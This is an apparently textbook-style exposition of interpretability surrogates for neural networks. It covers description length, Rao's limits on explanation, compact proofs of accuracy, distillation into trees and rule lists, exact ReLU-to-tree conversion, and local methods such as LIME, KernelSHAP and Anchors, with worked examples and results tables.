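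Description length also helps to decide when one feature should become several. Suppose concepts A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can have one feature for each concept, or three features for A alone, B alone and both together. The three-feature version always has a lower L0, because an input with both concepts activates one feature instead of two. Its description length can be calculated in bits from the entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is the average number of bits needed to report whether something with probability p has occurred.

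| How often A and B occur together | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When the concepts are independent, the third feature costs slightly more than it saves. When they usually occur together, it pays for itself.

A short description may still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can interpret each feature separately and add up the meanings. With 25,000 features there are over 300 million pairs, and nobody could learn how every pair interacts. Their formula leaves out the length of the dictionary, which becomes negligible per message over a large dataset. But someone has to find out what the features mean before any message makes sense, and that is a large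 part of the work of interpretation.

It also matters what the bits describe. SAEs give short descriptions of activations, while Bushnaq and colleagues aim for short descriptions of the weights in use on each input. They point out that the real goal is a short description of the computation, which has no principled general measure yet. Researchers have also used description length to score linear probes. Some researchers argue that each model has one correct sparsity level, in which case L0 should match that level rather than be minimised.

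### Parity, and the choice of language

The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network computes the parity of n random bits perfectly, and the surrogate is a decision tree that tests one bit at a time. A tree of depth less than n agrees with the network exactly half the time.

This is because the path to any leaf tests at most n − 1 bits, so at least one bit is untested. Flipping that bit changes the parity but leads to the same leaf. The inputs that reach the leaf therefore come in pairs, one odd and one even. The leaf gives both inputs in a pair the same answer, so it is right about exactly one of them.

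With 20 bits, a tree of depth 19 can have 524,288 leaves and still be useless. Adding one more level makes it perfect, with 1,048,576 leaves. A researcher who tried deeper and deeper trees would therefore see no improvement in fidelity until the last level.

But parity can be written in one short line of Python, `sum(x) % 2`. A decision diagram, which is a tree whose branches may merge again, needs 39 tests to compute it for 20 bits, because it just has to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* gives patterns of this kind as a reason to prefer diagrams to trees. A large residual may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong language for the surrogate.

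The result also depends on each bit being equally likely to be 0 or 1. If each of the 20 bits is 1 only 1% of the time, most strings contain no ones, and a surrogate that always answers 0 is right on 83% of inputs.

### Rao's theorem

Allowing any program avoids the choice between trees, lines and diagrams. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program in the new language can start with an interpreter for the old one. This doesn't contradict the parity example, because shallow trees and linear models are not general programming languages. The constant is negligible for very complex functions, but it could easily exceed the difference in complexity between two surrogates short enough for a person to read.

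Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, uses this measure to prove a limit on explanations. The setting involves four assumptions:

- The network is a function f, and only its outputs matter.
- An explanation is another function g, which gives an output for every input that f accepts.
- An explanation is simple enough for people if K(g) is below some threshold.
- The error is the difference between the outputs of f and g, either on average or in the worst case.

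By the theorem, if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g and f differ on at least one input. This is because if they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, and the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct, but the error it guarantees is very small. A network with 20-bit inputs might follow a simple rule with one arbitrary exception, and the rule alone would then be wrong on one input in about a million. The theorem also doesn't imply that large networks need long explanations, because K(f) can be far smaller than the number of weights. For example, a network with a million weights that computes parity has an exact one-line explanation. No algorithm can calculate K(f) in general, so the theorem doesn't provide a way to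 find out how simple a faithful surrogate for a given network could be.

A short program may also fail to explain anything. Suppose a script generates artificial data, trains a network on it with a fixed random seed, and runs the trained network on any given input. The script computes the same function as the network, so K(f) is at most the length of the script. By this definition the script is a simple and perfect explanation, but reading it doesn't reveal what the network learned.

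Rao also argues that random functions are impossible to explain. A random function from n bits to one bit is a table of 2ⁿ coin tosses, and Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. That claim is too strong, because a program that stores 90% of the table and guesses the rest is wrong on only about 5% of inputs. The proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, but it concerns random functions, and trained networks are not random tables.

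A smooth function here is one whose output changes by at most L when the input moves by one unit. Rao approximates such a function by dividing the input space into a grid and storing one value per cell. With L = 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, this general-purpose method needs 64 cells for two inputs between 0 and 1, and about a trillion for ten. A particular smooth function may need far fewer stored values. For example, a weighted sum of ten inputs takes only ten coefficients.

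Rao concludes from these limits that no regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The gap theorem alone doesn't support this conclusion, because an error on a single input may be negligible for a regulator's purposes.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Rao's theorem applies to all networks but can't give numbers for any particular one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) get such numbers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* by using an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A simpler explanation should make the proof shorter, and a more faithful one should make the bound higher.

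They trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average the models were right on 99.92% of inputs. Anyone can prove this by trying all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. An explanation allows a shorter proof:

1. Researchers study the weights and form an explanation. These models pay far more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one, and copy the number they attend to.
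2. They write a program that takes a model's weights and uses the explanation to check many inputs at once.
3. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program assumes whatever would hurt the model's accuracy most. Gross and colleagues call this "pessimal ablation".
4. They prove that, for any weights whatsoever, the program's result is never higher than the true accuracy.

Running the program on one model's weights then gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy for that model. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee is still true but weak. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs.

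| Proof | What it takes from the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model consists of three separate paths, and the order of the numbers hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention depends mainly on the size of each number | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model gets all the relevant inputs of this kind right, it also gets the more varied ones right. Checking fewer inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter than brute force and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof is a further 16 times shorter, but its guaranteed accuracy is another 25 points lower.

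The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lost points measure what the explanation left undetermined, plus the effect of assuming the worst about it. Faithfulness seems to matter. One step of the sub-cubic proofs replaces a table of attention scores with its single largest pattern, and among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be higher for models in which that pattern accounted for more of the table. The proof technique also matters. A better way of adding up worst cases raised the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

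Worst-case assumptions weaken a proof more as they accumulate. Suppose the explained part of a model puts the right answer 3 points ahead, and two unexplained parts can each shift the gap by up to 2 points. If those shifts are unrelated, they will rarely both be large and in the wrong direction. The proof must still allow for a shift of 4 points, so it can't certify the answer.

Gross and colleagues had this problem with the attention scores. The largest pattern in the table was about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the table with that pattern alone caused little error. The table is itself a product of several matrices, and simplifying each of them separately would have shortened the proof further. But that made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee was useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small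 errors don't build up.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity together. So far the evidence comes from a toy task and one-layer models without MLPs, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into those models. For larger networks, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst, but this would give up the guarantee that a proof provides.

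## Distilling a whole network into a tree, rule list or additive model

Gross and colleagues had to study a network's weights before they could explain it. *Distillation* only requires the ability to run the network. The network acts as a *teacher* that labels inputs, and a simpler model, the *student*, learns to reproduce those labels. For the loan-scoring network, the procedure would be:

1. Run the network on the applications in the training data and record its outputs. These take the place of the true record of who defaulted.
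2. Generate synthetic applications and run the network on them too.
3. Fit a small tree, rule list or additive model to all the recorded outputs.
4. Measure how often the surrogate agrees with the network on applications that played no part in step 3.

Distillation can use synthetic inputs because the network can label any input. Anyone with access to the network can get its prediction for an invented loan applicant, even though nobody knows whether that applicant would have defaulted.

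### Extracting trees, 1995 to 2017

A tree-growing algorithm has less data for choosing each split as the tree gets deeper. With 1,000 loan applications and even splits, a node five levels down has about 31 examples for choosing the next split. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that generates new inputs for each node to address this. TREPAN draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the node, and uses the network to label the result. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 inputs before each split.

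TREPAN first splits the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node with 10% of the inputs and 50% agreement scores 0.05, so it comes before a node with 40% of the inputs and 90% agreement, which scores 0.04. Each split can combine several conditions, such as "at least two of these three are true". Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits and compared them with trees that two standard algorithms had learned from the true labels. The table gives the better of those two.

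| Task | Network's accuracy | Distilled tree's accuracy | Accuracy of tree from true labels | Distilled tree's agreement with network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the reading of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% |

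The distilled trees were more accurate than those from the two standard algorithms on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer splits, averaging 10 on protein-coding DNA, compared with 66 and 155 for the standard algorithms.

Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can generate a 19-year-old applicant with 30 years of credit history. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fitted a mixture of bell curves to the training inputs, which preserves some of the correlations between features. Their method samples directly from the part of this distribution that a node covers. An older method sampled from the whole distribution and discarded inputs that didn't reach the node, so if only one input in 1,000 reached it, the method would need about 1,000 draws to get each usable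 input.

Bastani and colleagues' trees had higher fidelity than trees from CART, a standard algorithm, on all five datasets where the original model was a neural network. For skin diseases, their tree's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 0.997, compared with 0.964 for CART.

Bastani and colleagues also extracted trees repeatedly from a single random forest (a large collection of trees that vote) that predicted diabetes risk. When they sampled 2,000 inputs per node, 52% of the corresponding nodes in two extracted trees matched. With 20,000, 67% matched, so a third still differed. They prove that the trees converge as the sample grows, but only to the tree produced by choosing one split at a time, which may not be the best one.

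The diabetes tree was still useful. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classified those with certain unrelated diagnoses as low risk. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who might have advised them on how to lower their risk. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in the forest too. They also checked the surrogates' answers to four of their user study questions against the forest. The answers from the tree were all correct, but one from a rule list was wrong.

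Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the tree itself. Each node in a soft tree computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and converts it into a probability of going right:

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each leaf holds a set of class probabilities that is the same for every input, and the prediction comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. Because p changes smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once, as it does a neural network. The training targets were a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions.

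| Task | Network's accuracy | Distilled soft tree | Soft tree from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.21% | 96.76% | 94.45% |
| Letter (measurements of capital letters) | 95.9% (several networks combined) | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Connect4 (who wins from a given position) | – | 80.60% | 78.63% |

Distillation closed about half of the accuracy gap between tree and network on MNIST, but only a sixth on Letter. The two models' accuracies also limit the tree's fidelity to the network. On Letter, the tree must disagree with the networks on at least 14.9% of inputs, the difference between the two accuracies, and could disagree on up to 23.1%.

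The MNIST tree reaches an answer in at most eight decisions, but each decision uses a separate weight for each of 784 pixels. A reader has to view the weights as an image and guess what they detect. This can work, as in the Connect4 tree, where the first node separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

### Newer solvers for trees and rules

TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues both choose splits one at a time, so an early choice can rule out a better tree. Newer solvers search for the best tree of a given size and can prove that they have found it. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, several studies found that such trees are a few percentage points more accurate on new data than trees grown one split at a time. Exact search is slow, and recent work tries to make it practical. SPLIT (2025)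 optimises the upper levels of a tree exactly and chooses the lower splits one at a time. A 2025 method by Röber and colleagues builds rule-based models for large datasets by repeatedly generating a promising rule and adjusting the rules' weights.

These solvers learn from true labels. The survey suggests, as a possibility rather than established practice, that researchers could use them to distil a network by replacing the labels with the network's outputs. This would remove an ambiguity in the older results, where a tree may disagree with the network because it is too small or because the search missed a better tree of the same size. If the best possible tree of depth five still disagrees with the network on 10% of the sampled inputs, a better search at that depth could not reduce the disagreement on those inputs.

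Another approach uses the network's internal activations. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that distils a network into a tree in polynomial time, provided the activations linearly encode the tree's intermediate steps. This is faster than the best known algorithms that learn trees from data or queries alone. Soft trees can also now be trained without a teacher network. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains one to plan bridge maintenance, then converts it into an ordinary tree with yes-or-no splits and prunes it.

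### Why fidelity and accuracy differ

On the promoter task, Craven and Shavlik's tree agreed with the true labels (87.6%) more often than with the network (85.7%). There are only two classes, so the three percentages in that row determine how the errors overlap:

| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 81.95% | 8.65% |
| Network wrong | 5.65% | 3.75% |

The promoter network was wrong on 9.4% of the examples, and its tree reproduced only 40% of those errors. On the voting task, the tree reproduced 83% of the network's errors. A user who wanted to know where the promoter network fails would learn little from its tree, even though the tree is a good classifier.

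Conversely, a surrogate with high fidelity can have poor accuracy, and additive models make it easy to see how. Such a model has the form

g(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

so a reader can plot each feature's contribution as a separate curve. It cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. Suppose a network computes x₁ × x₂, with both inputs independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best additive surrogate is x₁/2 + x₂/2 − 1/4, which explains 86% of the variance. If the inputs instead range from −1 to 1, the best additive surrogate is the constant 0 and explains nothing. The 14% that is missing in the first case is the whole interaction, and it may be the reason for using a network at all.

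A linear model is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. *Faithful to What?* defines a network's *linearity score* as the R² of the best linear surrogate, measured against the network's outputs. For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. The R² values against the actual costs were:

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
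| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network beat a linear model fitted directly to the costs, but the surrogate did worse than that model. Some loss is unavoidable, since no linear model can beat the directly fitted one on the data used for fitting. But the gap of 0.11 in R² is surprisingly large. If the fits and the scores all came from the same data, a linear correction could raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from this particular network or from the split between training and test data.

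A low linearity score can also result from using a straight line as the surrogate. One network learned the curve x · sin(x) with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best line through it is flat. An additive model could represent the curve exactly, because there is only one input.

In a third experiment, a network trained on Californian areas with middling incomes predicted house prices. The surrogate imitated the network about equally well in those areas and in the richest ones, with a linearity score of about 0.65 in both. The surrogate's typical error was larger than the network's in the middling areas (0.72 against 0.52) but smaller in the richest areas (0.84 against 0.93), where the network was less reliable.

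### Students that could match the teacher but don't

A small tree may fail to match a network because it can't represent what the network computes. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) excluded that explanation by using neural networks as students, often with the same architecture as the teacher. A student with the same architecture would match the teacher perfectly if it had the same weights.

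This worked on an easy task: a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits and its student agreed on over 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger network and a student with the same architecture agreed on less than 80% of test images, even when the student also trained on synthetic images. The highest agreement with any method of altering the training images was 86%, for a student of five networks combined.

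To find the cause, Stanton and colleagues tried more data, different data and larger students, but these made little difference. The students often failed to match the teacher even on their training images, where agreement fell to 60% when the images were most heavily altered. In a simplified experiment, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised this agreement only from 79% to 83%.

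Finally, they started the student from a blend of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the blend, training still ended in a poor solution. At 37.5%, agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%. So a faithful student existed, but training from a random start did not find it.

Agreement needs a baseline here too, because two models with accuracies of 95% and 75% must agree on at least 70% of inputs even if they are unrelated. As a control, Stanton and colleagues compared the teacher with students of a different, independently trained teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. The same control would be useful for trees.

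Closer imitation did not reliably make the students more accurate either. On CIFAR-100, when teacher and student had the same architecture, students that agreed more with the teacher were less accurate. Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found a strong positive correlation between fidelity and the accuracy gained from distillation, across several datasets and amounts of data, though fidelity never reached 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance, and a negative one on two sets of arithmetic problems.

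### Matching the network on every input

Some researchers, notably Cynthia Rudin, object to approximate surrogates in high-stakes decisions. One response is to require that the surrogate match the network on every input, which is always possible for networks with ReLU units. Each unit either outputs zero (off) or passes its total along unchanged (on). Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum. A tree can therefore test the units one by one and store a weighted sum at each leaf.

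Take a network with two inputs and two units, whose output is ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its exact tree has four leaves:

| Is x₁ > x₂? | Is x₁ + x₂ > 1? | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| Yes | No | x₁ − x₂ |
| Yes | Yes | 2x₁ − 1 |

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent tree of this kind, but the tree can be very large. The construction in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) turns a network with n units into a tree of depth n, which can have up to 2ⁿ leaves. That is about a million leaves for 20 units and about 10³⁰ for 100. Conversely, *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) uses M units to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves.

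Many of these leaves may be impossible to reach. With two inputs, a single layer of 20 units divides the plane with 20 lines, which form at most 211 regions. But the limit rises quickly with the number of inputs, and with 20 inputs all of the roughly one million on/off combinations of units can occur.

In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) present a faster conversion algorithm that also handles networks for images and sequences. They acknowledge that it may still scale badly on image tasks. The resulting tree matches the network exactly, but each split involves many features at once, so the tree may be too complex to read. The researchers therefore use it to calculate how much each feature contributes to the output, and show people those numbers instead.

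Exact surrogates for tree ensembles such as random forests can also be hard to compute and very large. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) gives an algorithm for finding the smallest single tree that makes the same predictions as an ensemble, and proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles* (2023) proves that any ensemble of k trees with s splits each can be replaced by one tree with (s + 1)ᵏ − 1 splits that classifies the training set identically. For ten trees with seven splits each, that is about a billion splits. The paper also proves that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable.

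Much of this size comes from handling inputs that hardly matter. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) reports that, on six problems, pruning made the exact trees much simpler with no apparent effect on the quality of their predictions. The combinatorial optimisation survey describes work from 2026 on shrinking ensembles that makes the compromise explicit. Yajima and Matsui require an exact match only in the region where realistic inputs lie, and Akkerman and colleagues further restrict it to inputs on which the ensemble is confident.

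### The same answers for different reasons

A surrogate can match a network perfectly on realistic inputs without showing which features the network uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that are always equal in the data. The original model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero. The two models always agree on such data, but the surrogate uses the wrong feature. Correlations in real data are weaker, but they can still let a surrogate replace a feature people would object to with others that seem acceptable.

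Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how surrogates affect trust, using 41 law students and a model for bail decisions. The model was itself a readable set of rules, so some participants could see how it really worked. Only 9.1% of them trusted the model enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of participants who saw a surrogate that had 98.2% fidelity but left out the objectionable features.

Synthetic inputs can expose such a substitution. If a researcher draws x₁ and x₂ separately, as TREPAN does, the two rules in the proof disagree half the time. But a surrogate that must also fit these inputs has to use some of its few splits on combinations that never occur in practice, leaving fewer for realistic inputs.

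## Local linear surrogates: LIME and its relatives

A tree that stands in for a whole network has to divide its few splits among all possible inputs. A local surrogate only has to match the network near one input, so it can be much simpler. The best-known way to fit one is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME only needs to run the network, whereas local replacement models, which each apply to one prompt, also use its internal activations.

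### The steps of LIME

1. Split the input into components that a person can understand. These are usually words for a text and patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, for an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies of the input by removing components at random, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the output, usually the probability of one class.
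4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original input.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted data, with at most K nonzero coefficients.
6. Report the coefficients, along with the local R² to show how well the linear model fits.

Step 5 looks for the linear model g that minimises

sum over copies of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, z′ lists its components as 1 (present) or 0 (removed), and f is the network. The penalty Ω enforces the cap of K coefficients. The weight, or kernel, is

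π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the copy and the original input x, and σ is the *bandwidth*. A larger bandwidth gives distant copies more influence. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a regression method that pushes many coefficients to zero, and then refits the rest without that pressure.

The local R² is the usual R² with each copy weighted by π. It is best calculated on copies not used in the fit. With 500 components, 1,000 copies and no cap on the coefficients, even a fit to pure noise has an R² of about 0.5 on the copies used to fit it.

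A hypothetical classifier gives the phrase "not bad" an 80% chance of being positive. Keeping or removing each word gives four possible copies. In this example, D² is the number of words removed and σ = 1.

| Words kept | Network's output | Weight | LIME's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad | 0.80 | 1 | 0.74 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| bad | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

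The coefficients are 0.48 for "not" and 0.18 for "bad", and the local R² is 0.68. In the surrogate, "bad" makes the phrase more positive. This is true of the network when "bad" appears with "not", but "bad" on its own lowers the network's output from 0.50 to 0.10, and no weighted sum can represent both effects.

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers simple enough to check, which used at most ten words for any product review. On average, LIME found over 90% of those words. This shows that LIME can identify the relevant components, but it doesn't test the size of their coefficients. In another experiment, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photos in which all the wolves and none of the huskies had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell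 from ten to three, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

The choice of components limits what LIME can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos as "retro". No set of patches explains that prediction, because the tone belongs to the whole image.

### How KernelSHAP changes the weights

LIME's kernel is a reasonable guess rather than the result of a derivation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, instead started from three requirements:

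- The surrogate must match the network exactly on the input being explained.
- A component that is missing from that input must contribute nothing.
- If the network changes so that a component adds at least as much as before, whichever other components are present, its coefficient must not fall.

Only one set of coefficients satisfies all three. These are the Shapley values from game theory, which average the effect of adding a component over every order in which the components could be added. KernelSHAP calculates them with a regression like LIME's, but without a complexity penalty and with the weights

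π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s))

where M is the number of components, s is the number present in the copy, and C(M, s) is the number of different copies with s components. With ten components, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, which is 70 times the weight of a copy that keeps five. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, which forces the surrogate to match the network on the blank input and the complete one.

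LIME gives a perturbed input less weight the more components it is missing, but KernelSHAP gives an almost blank input as much weight as an almost complete one. KernelSHAP is therefore local only in that its components come from one input.

For "not bad", KernelSHAP's coefficients are 0.30 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Adding "bad" raises the output by 0.40 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.40 when it isn't, so its average effect is zero. The surrogate is exact for the full phrase and the blank input, but it is off by 0.40 for each word alone. LIME and KernelSHAP use the same four outputs, but only LIME gives "bad" a nonzero coefficient. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) includes a comparison, with a decision tree as the original model, in which switching kernels reversed the direction of some estimated effects.

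An exact calculation for M components needs 2ᴹ copies, which is over a million when M is 20. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that KernelSHAP uses far fewer in practice, so its results are estimates. By default, KernelSHAP also fills in removed features as if they were independent of the ones that remain.

### How Anchors trades precision against coverage

The rule "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the network predicts 'positive'" handles "not bad" better than a weighted sum does. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced LIME's linear model with rules of this kind. A rule's *precision* is how often the network gives the same answer as for the original input on altered copies that satisfy the rule. Its *coverage* is the share of all altered copies that satisfy it. The algorithm searches for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of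 at least 95%. It adds one condition at a time, keeps the ten most promising rules at each stage, and samples more copies until it has estimated their precision with enough confidence.

Each added condition can only reduce coverage. A rule that lists every feature of the input is perfectly precise but hardly ever applies to anything else. A rule with no conditions is precise enough if the network produces the same output for nearly every altered copy as for the original. Precision therefore has to be compared with a baseline, just as agreement does.

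Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME by simulating users who saw one explanation and then predicted a network's answers on new cases. The simulated users applied an anchor only where its conditions held. LIME doesn't indicate where its coefficients apply, so one simulated user applied them everywhere. Another applied them only when the linear model was confident, with a cutoff chosen on the test data to match the precision of anchors. These are the results for the neural networks:

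| Task | Precision, anchors | Precision, LIME everywhere | Coverage, anchors | Coverage, LIME with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loan default | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

The anchors' high precision comes with low coverage. On the rearrest task, the average anchor applied to only about one case in 90. An anchor limits disagreement with the original model to about 5% inside its region and makes no prediction outside it.

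In a study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor were right on 93% to 100% of the cases they felt confident enough to answer, depending on the task. With one LIME explanation the range was 58% to 98%, and on one task the students did worse than with no explanation. But they attempted more cases with LIME. After a second explanation on the income task, students with LIME were right on a slightly higher share of the cases they answered than those with anchors (89.9% against 87.4%).

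Anchors are least useful near a decision boundary. When a model gave one person a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions and showed little except that almost any change would alter the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear explanation may be better in such cases.

### Which neighbourhood?

An anchor states where it applies, whereas a LIME explanation depends on a bandwidth that the reader may never see. The cubic from the start shows why this matters. Suppose we want to explain f(x) = x³ at x = 0, using inputs spread evenly over a window from −h to h. The same calculation as before gives the best slope:

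(h⁴/5) / (h²/3) = 0.6h²

| Window | Fitted slope | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.019 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.84 | 0.00015 |

The slope changes by a factor of 100, but R² doesn't change, because a cubic on a small window is a scaled-down copy of the cubic on a large one. The squared error and the variance both shrink in proportion to h⁶, so their ratio stays the same. R² therefore can't be used to choose among these windows, and choosing by typical error would always select the smallest.

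At x = 1, where the true slope is 3, R² does depend on the window. It is 0.84 for inputs from 0 to 2, 0.94 from 0.5 to 1.5, and 0.997 from 0.9 to 1.1. For most smooth functions, R² rises in this way as the window shrinks, because the function is nearly straight over a small enough window. A network with ReLU units is exactly linear around almost every input, so a tiny window gives a perfect fit. But choosing the window with the highest R² would then always mean choosing the smallest one, where the fit describes only tiny changes to the input.

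The right neighbourhood for fitting a surrogate depends on the changes the reader has in mind. A loan applicant who could raise their income by 10% needs to know how the network responds over that range, even if a straight line fits a smaller range better. Han and colleagues proved that no surrogate from a simple class can fit every neighbourhood, which implies that the choice depends on the reader's purpose in other applications too.

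### When a relevant feature gets a coefficient of zero

For tables of numbers, LIME usually divides each feature into bins that hold equal shares of the training data, four by default. The component for income is then "income is in the same bin as this applicant's". Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what coefficients a slightly simplified version of this procedure produces when the original model is itself linear. With enough samples, the coefficient for feature j approaches

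βⱼ = aⱼ · (mean inside the bin − mean outside the bin)

where aⱼ is the feature's true slope, and the means are weighted averages of the feature over the samples. (The published formula looks different but is equivalent.) A feature that the model ignores has a slope of zero and so gets a coefficient of zero, as it should. But a feature that matters also gets zero if the two means happen to be equal.

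Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrate this with f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a bandwidth of 1, the coefficients are about 11.4 and −4.1, although the function is equally steep in both features. At a bandwidth of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient is zero while the first's is not. They also prove that the surrogate's output at the input being explained is generally wrong, even though the original is linear. The surrogate is linear in the bins rather than in the features.

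The simplified version weights samples by their actual distance from the input. The standard software only counts how many features fall in a different bin. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), Garreau and von Luxburg show that, as a result, no choice of bandwidth can cancel a linear model's coefficients. The number of bins still can. Suppose a feature ranges evenly from −10 to 10, the model's slope is 1, and the input is x = 1:

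| Bins | Bin containing x = 1 | Mean inside | Mean outside | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | −0.83 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In their experiment with ten such features, going from four bins to five moved every coefficient close to zero. The sign can also mislead. With four bins, the coefficient is 3.33 at x = 1 but −3.33 at x = −1, although the slope is 1 everywhere. The coefficient compares the bin containing x with the other bins, so it doesn't measure the effect of a small increase in x.

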